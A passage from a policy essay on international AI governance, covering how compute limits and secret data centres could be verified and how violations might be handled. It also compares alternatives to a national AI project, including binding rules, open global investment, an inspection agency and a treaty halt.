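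None of these methods is ready to support a treaty. Baker and colleagues believe that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports a more optimistic estimate that the necessary technology would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the hardware at several billion dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national project include a verification unit, which would work on this kind of hardware and on common standards with other countries.

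Until the devices are ready, inspectors could check a complete shutdown much more easily than a limit. Chips without power can't train anything, and an inspector can confirm that a building has no electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the last resort when other methods leave doubt. It would cost the owners far more than a limit, because they would also lose all their permitted work.

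### Intelligence and whistleblowers

People can reveal what satellites and sensors miss. A former employee might know the location of a hidden site, its purpose and the official who approved it. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate methods. These could begin with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

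As with leaks of model weights, the chance that someone talks rises with the number of people who know, so a secret project would keep its staff small. A government could also choose loyal staff and threaten their families, and AI systems could replace many of the people who might talk. MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers rewards and a safe place to live, but they would first have to leave the country or contact someone abroad.

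Governments can spy on suspected projects without anyone's permission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses using human sources and hacking to learn how capable a secret project's models have become, and rates the feasibility of hacking as medium, with one to three years of preparation. However, intelligence can be hard to share, because a government may be unable to persuade others without revealing how it found a hidden data centre, and may lose its source if it does.

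### How much several methods add

No single method is reliable, so most proposals combine several. Suppose satellites have a 30 percent chance of finding a secret project, financial records 40 percent and whistleblowers 50 percent. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 percent, so the chance that at least one finds it is 79 percent.

The three detection methods are unlikely to be independent. A small underground site with a few loyal workers and chips bought for cash might escape all of them. If 40 percent of secret projects are hidden this well, the methods must catch 50, 67 and 83 percent of the rest to keep their overall success rates of 30, 40 and 50 percent. Together they would then catch about 97 percent of the less hidden projects, but only 58 percent of all secret projects.

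Even 58 percent could be too optimistic, because a government that knew about the blind spot would deliberately hide its project there. A fourth detection method with the same weakness would not help, but one that worked underground might help a great deal, even if it were less accurate. An agreement could also require states to declare the chips they already held when it began, since a state that hid its data centre well might still have left a trail when it bought the hardware.

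### How long a secret project could last

A secret project can break a size limit long before it becomes dangerous. The most detailed recent estimate of how long that would take comes from "Plan A", a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which the United States and China jointly control AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. The forecasters who created the scenario call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

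In the scenario, the two countries trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario, reports that the forecasters expect this to account for 98.5 percent of chips. They calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage.

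Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips, and 1.5 percent of them is about 300,000. If each did 10^15 operations a second, they could reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over a month. The forecasters' estimate of a decade is much longer because a project needs more than one big training run to overtake everyone else. It also has to find new methods by experiment, with a small fraction of the legal projects' computing power.

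What the secret project could do with its chips depends on how quickly algorithms improve and whether it can copy the improvements. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year and the project obtained every improvement, after three years its 300,000 chips could do what would take 8 million today. Plan A proposes that the two governments limit which abilities companies may develop, which might slow these improvements. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, countries that distrust each other will no longer be able to make such a deal.

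If the estimate is right, even poor detection would be useful. With a 20 percent chance of discovery each year, a project that needed ten years would have an 89 percent chance of being found before it finished, compared with 36 percent for a project that needed two. Signing an agreement early, while secret projects would still be far from success, therefore gives a country's inspectors more time to find them.

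### A rehearsal between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union tested a disputed verification method together before relying on it. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it, and they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. The Soviet Union preferred to measure seismic waves, which instruments can record from far away. The United States wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed the cable.

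In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists bring equipment to their test sites. The scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August and a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

The treaty limited the size of something both countries were already doing, as a compute limit would. The experiment shows that rivals can learn whether a method works, and how much it reveals, before they agree to rely on it. In an AI version, American and Chinese engineers could fit sensors to one data centre in each country and try to tell permitted work from a forbidden training run. Each side could also try to fool the other's equipment.

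Detecting a secret data centre would be harder than detecting a nuclear test, because a bomb shakes the ground and computing makes no comparable signal. The two countries would therefore learn more from a joint experiment about monitoring known sites than about finding hidden ones. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether the parties can verify it, so it may make sense to prepare these measures before anyone agrees on a limit.

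### Responding to a suspected violation

A suspicious finding is rarely proof. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a country has a secret project. The inspectors' methods would raise an alarm 79 percent of the time if it did, and 10 percent of the time if it didn't. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the project exists is only 29 percent. Suppose a follow-up inspection would confirm 90 percent of real projects and wrongly confirm 5 percent of false alarms. If it confirmed this project, the chance would rise to 88 percent.

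Baker and colleagues recommend starting with the steps that do the least harm. The other parties first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site. If doubts remain, they can demand closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown of the chips or a limited penalty. They can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as in nuclear agreements. But a state might refuse because the building holds an unrelated military secret, so the agreement would need a way to inspect the chips without seeing what else is in the building.

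The parties also have to decide who is responsible for a violation. A company might have broken the rules without its government's knowledge, or rented chips to a customer who lied about their use. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations on their own territory. Reporting a hidden project would help to clear a government, which would come under suspicion if it said nothing about a project it should have noticed.

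If the violation is confirmed, the other countries could cut off trade, chips or the benefits they give to countries that comply. They could also stop complying themselves, which would restart the race. Finke considers two ways to enforce the agreement. In one, countries hold keys to each other's AI hardware and can stop it directly. In the other, they rely on sanctions or take the case to the UN Security Council, and a great power complies mainly to protect its reputation. The United States and China can both veto the council's decisions, so the second approach would be weakest against the two countries most able to build frontier AI.

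Other countries have less time to respond if the cheat already has a working data centre. Finke notes that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, which would give other countries some warning. A hidden site already running 100,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The closer the parties think a rival is to superintelligence, the more tempted they will be to skip the early steps of a response and attack.

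Acting on a false alarm could be disastrous. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because of intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. UN inspectors had been back in the country for less than four months and had found no such weapons. A missile strike on a Chinese or American data centre would also risk nuclear war, and the data centre might have been used only for ordinary work such as weather forecasting.

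An agreement could reduce this danger by setting deadlines in advance, for example a week to explain a suspicious finding and a month to allow an inspection. The suspect chips would stay off in the meantime, so a guilty country could not use the delay to finish its model at that site. An innocent country would lose a few weeks of computing there.

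## Alternatives to a government project

A government that decides against running an AI project can still try to make AI development safer. It could impose binding rules on companies, admit international inspectors, or encourage companies to sell shares around the world. It could also join other states in halting the most dangerous work. The table compares these options with a centralised national project on whether they reduce racing, protect model weights, limit the concentration of power and could be ready in time.

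| Option | Racing | Protection of weights | Concentration of power | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised national project | Less at home, perhaps more abroad | Stronger, but a bigger target | High | Probably years |
| Binding rules for companies | Less at home, little change abroad | Better if the law requires it and the state helps | Several companies stay independent | Months or years |
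| Open Global Investment | Perhaps slightly less between states | Little change | Wide ownership, but perhaps not wide control | Months for the first steps |
| International inspection | Less if the standards are strict | Slightly better | Creates no new AI developer | Probably years |
| Treaty halt | Little while the treaty holds | Existing models still need it | Nobody gains superintelligence, but a few states supervise everyone | Unknown, because governments don't yet want one |

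### Binding rules for private companies

A law that covers every frontier developer in a country lets each of them take precautions without falling behind the others. One example is the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants before any company uses a new model to improve future ones. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield describes how simple reporting duties could grow into a full set of controls:

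- **Before training**, companies would tell the government about large runs. Later they would have to assess the risks, and eventually get approval.
- **On security**, they would report how they protect their weights. Later they would have to meet fixed standards, with help from intelligence agencies at the highest levels.
- **During training**, data centres would report how customers use their chips, and inspectors would check the reports.
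- **Before release**, companies would share their test results. Later, independent testers would examine each model and a regulator could block it.

The government could enforce these rules by letting only compliant companies buy large numbers of advanced chips. The rules would achieve much of what supporters expect from a merger, and the companies could still compete and expose each other's mistakes. But a regulator with the power to block training runs could use it to punish a company that has annoyed the president. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make this harder.

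Each country's AI rules apply only within its borders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of these governments address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. South Korea has a general AI law, Britain and Australia rely on many lesser instruments, and Chile and Nigeria each have one proposal and nothing in force.

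The effect on America's lead over China matters more than any of these differences. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. If American companies had to wait 75 days after each of three successive models, they would wait about seven and a half months in total. The real delay would be shorter because companies could do other work while they waited. China might slow down too if it had fewer new American models to learn from. Still, strict rules in one country could use up much of its lead.

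Governments could bypass voluntary arrangements. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) considers a voluntary regulator that would match developers for cooperation, and accepts that American and Chinese government programmes could bypass it. The paper argues that little would be lost, because export controls and investment rules already keep the two programmes from cooperating. But the regulator would then have no influence over the race between them.

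Belfield would extend the rules abroad by controlling the supply of chips. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulations. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled good used in nuclear technology. Like MAGIC's export controls, the agreement would put less pressure on China as China learns to make its own chips. Belfield expects that such institutions may take years or decades to build.

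### Selling shares to the world

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that AI companies stay in the private sector but let people and governments everywhere buy shares. In its main example, AGI Corp sells shares on a stock exchange, and one foreign country might own as much as 20 percent. The host government, probably the United States, sets safety rules and can stop dangerous work. It also promises not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. The model could have one such company or several, and Bostrom takes no position on which is better.

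His case is largely practical. Anyone with access to the stock market can already invest in Google's parent company, Meta and most of the leading chip suppliers, so the model is close to what exists now. It doesn't need a treaty or a huge public budget, and AI companies would probably prefer it to nationalisation. *open global investment comparisons and critique* estimates that setting it up would take months, compared with years for a national or international project, though some of the page's ratings are its own guesses.

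Bostrom also thinks the model would threaten other countries less than a national project would. A Chinese investor would profit from an American company's success and have some say in how the company used its technology. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, this would lower the enmity between the two sides. With a lead of 0.2, a fall in enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 would cut the risk of disaster from 60 to 50 percent. Bostrom doesn't expect shares alone to make China give up its own projects, since the United States could still refuse to sell it the best AI models. He only hopes they would make China hurry a little less.

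Bostrom compares the fairness of a national project and open investment using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom guesses that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92 today. Open investment would therefore be slightly less unequal than a national project, though still very unequal.

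This compares who owns the company, which can differ greatly from who controls it. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares, which founders or selected countries might hold, carry 1,000. If 1 percent of all shares were special, they would carry 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations and that votes, like shares, should ideally be widely spread, but existing founders would have to agree to give up control.

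Well-meaning owners may also be unable to make the whole industry safe. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* presents a mathematical model in which some investors accept lower profits to fund safe AGI, but their company still can't minimise the harm from unrestricted products released by profit-seeking rivals. Open Global Investment therefore depends heavily on the government's safety rules, which are as hard to enforce across borders as any others.

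### Whether shareholders could keep control

Shareholders normally control a company through its board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Forethought warns that the chief executive of a company with AGI might outwit the board, conspire with it or ignore it. Investors could sue, but a case can take months. Bostrom himself expects that if AI improves very fast, much will depend on the character of a few people in key posts.

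Bostrom replies that both the company and the host government would have to agree before a dangerous model went ahead, whereas a national project needs only the government's consent. The second approval is an advantage as long as the two remain independent and the government knows what the company is doing. It offers no protection if they work together, and foreign shareholders could do little to stop them.

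The government could also break its promise and seize the company. Bostrom thinks AGI companies would be more exposed to this than defence contractors. Contractors protect themselves partly by putting factories in important political districts, but an AGI company might employ few people, make enormous profits and get the blame for mass unemployment. He hopes that the company's rich and influential American investors would oppose a seizure. The company could also keep some data centres and weights abroad, or let a group of countries jointly shut down its American data centres.

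These defences conflict with some of the other tests. Weights stored in several countries are harder to protect from spies, and a company that sells shares to the public may have to disclose information that helps its competitors. A government also needs enough power over the company to stop a dangerous training run quickly, and much of that power would be useful in a takeover.

Bostrom argues that American property law would still protect foreign partners better than a treaty, because Congress can override a treaty with a later law, while the Constitution requires compensation for seized property. But his example of the Black Hills shows the limits of compensation. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the land to the Sioux Nation, but the US military seized it in 1876–77 after a gold discovery there. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million in 1980, and they have refused the money because they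 want the land back. Foreign investors in a seized AGI company might likewise be paid years later but have no say over the AGI.

Forethought expects that the government would take over a private company that was about to build AGI. The result would be a national project after all, set up in a hurry and without other countries. If that is right, a government that wants to keep companies private should still plan how it would share and limit its control in an emergency.

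### Inspection without joint development

Some people who want international action on AI regard a joint laboratory as a distraction. They argue that merging the leading companies, combined with a pause, might make AI much safer, but that the companies would resist. A new laboratory is more realistic, but it would probably start two or three generations behind and become one more competitor. In their view, the main obstacle to safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research can't fix.

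One alternative is to begin with a treaty that forbids the most dangerous kinds of AI, and then create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that countries obey it. Proponents argue that creating a new inspectorate is easier than merging rival companies. The ozone treaties are a precedent for agreeing on a goal first and adding detailed limits later. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the IAEA began work in 1957, 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty strengthened its role. An AI agency might also start before countries agree on what to forbid.

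The usual objection to inspection is that it leaves the competing developers in place. In an extension of the race model, how much this matters depends on how strict the standards are. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the risk without inspectors is 80 percent. If inspectors could hold every developer to a safety level of at least 0.7, the laggard could no longer speed up by going below that level. The leader could then raise its own safety level to almost 0.9, the minimum plus its lead, and still win. The risk would fall to about 10 percent without a merger. If the developers agreed only on a minimum of 0.1, the leader could raise its level to almost 0.3, and the risk would still be about 70 percent.

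This assumes that inspectors can measure precautions, which is much harder than counting chips. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage thinks an agency could track the ten largest data centres and most capable models, but doubts it would easily notice if a company had switched off an important safety feature to speed up automated research. He still supports the idea because common standards would assure each developer that the others were taking at least basic precautions.

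Brundage uses Iran to show the limits of inspections. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about the country's nuclear programme, but Israel and the United States reportedly disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and the inspections did not prevent the bombing of Iran. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate. By contrast, Brundage thinks it is possible, though far from certain, that a dangerous change in an AI system could take only hours or even seconds.

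An agency would also take time to build. Critics cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) point out that AI may advance faster than institutions can respond, that private companies play a much larger role in AI than in nuclear technology, and that countries don't agree on its dangers as they did on those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. *The Open-Weight Paradox* mentions a proposal for a first version of an international agency by 2028. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), most of the technical tools such proposals rely on are not yet good enough.

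Some preparation for a treaty can happen before it takes effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the treaty's organisation has developed a network of more than 330 monitoring facilities. An AI agency could likewise train inspectors and test its equipment at willing companies while governments are still negotiating.

### A halt by treaty

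A halt would reduce racing the most, because nobody could get ahead by training a larger model without cheating. It would have to cover almost every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's proposal, estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. MIRI expects the two countries together could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join.

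MIRI acknowledges that with a halt, the world would give up some benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. It also sees some danger that governments would misuse the controls, though less than on the current path. MIRI accepts that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. But waiting for a disaster to change governments' minds could make the treaty much harder to enforce, because by then there would be more capable models, more chips and better algorithms.

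### How a halt could end

Governments may be more willing to stop if they know how they could start again. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none of them lists conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Most instead explain how a single country can leave. He considers several ways to decide when countries could raise the compute limit:

- **A fixed date** is easy to check, but AI may be no safer by then, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race.
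- **Agreement among experts** that AI is safe would address the real question, but governments might not accept the experts' judgement.
- **A period without AI accidents** would be only weak evidence about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an accident on purpose.
- **A global AI project** could take over development under the supervision of the treaty's members.

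MIRI makes a cautious, globally monitored project one of its conditions for ending the halt. The members would first stop all training above the limit, then set up the project, which alone could exceed the limit, a little at a time. The halt would then become a monopoly like MAGIC, and people who object to MAGIC's exemption from its own ban would object to this project's exemption too.

Finke finds this condition easy to check, but points out that it would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation and that the project could become more powerful than any of its members. The condition could also give a single country leverage over the others. If the treaty said that the halt could end only after both the United States and China had joined the project, either could prolong the halt indefinitely by refusing to join, even if researchers had solved the safety problems. China might stay out while it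 built up its chip industry, or until the others offered it more votes. The United States might stay out to avoid sharing its best methods.

The treaty could avoid this veto by letting the project start once a certain number of countries had joined. But if the project started without China, China would have to stay below the limit while its rivals exceeded it, and would probably leave the treaty. The right to leave also weakens the veto, because the other countries could withdraw if one country blocked the project for too long, though they would then be back in a race.

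Finke prefers a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. This plan shifts bargaining power to countries that want to resume, because if every member has to agree to an extension, any one of them can end the halt by refusing. Finke suggests that the treaty could instead require only some members to agree, but the United States and China would each probably insist on being among them.

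Countries therefore have to decide which risk is worse. Requiring unanimous agreement to end the halt would let one country delay safe and useful AI for years, while requiring it to continue the halt would let one country restart the race before anyone knows how to make AI safe.

### Which alternatives can be combined with a project

Binding rules and inspection can be combined with every kind of project. A government could run the largest training runs itself and regulate companies that train smaller models or sell products based on the government's models. An exclusive international project would need inspection to enforce its monopoly. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes an earlier plan by Belfield for an inspection agency and a joint project to train frontier models, which would reinforce each other. Under this plan, only countries that accepted the agency's checks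 could build up large amounts of computing power.

Open Global Investment rules out nationalisation, since the government's promise not to seize the company is central to it, but it could still allow a monopoly. Bostrom notes that the government could license a single company and ban or merge the others, creating a privately owned centralised project. Like any domestic monopoly, this would reduce racing within the country but concentrate power.

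A complete halt rules out any project that trains models above the limit, whether a government or a company runs it. Governments could still use the halt to design a joint project, build secure data centres for it and agree on who would control it. They would have to do this openly, because a country that saw its rival preparing a large data centre might reasonably suspect it was about to leave the treaty.
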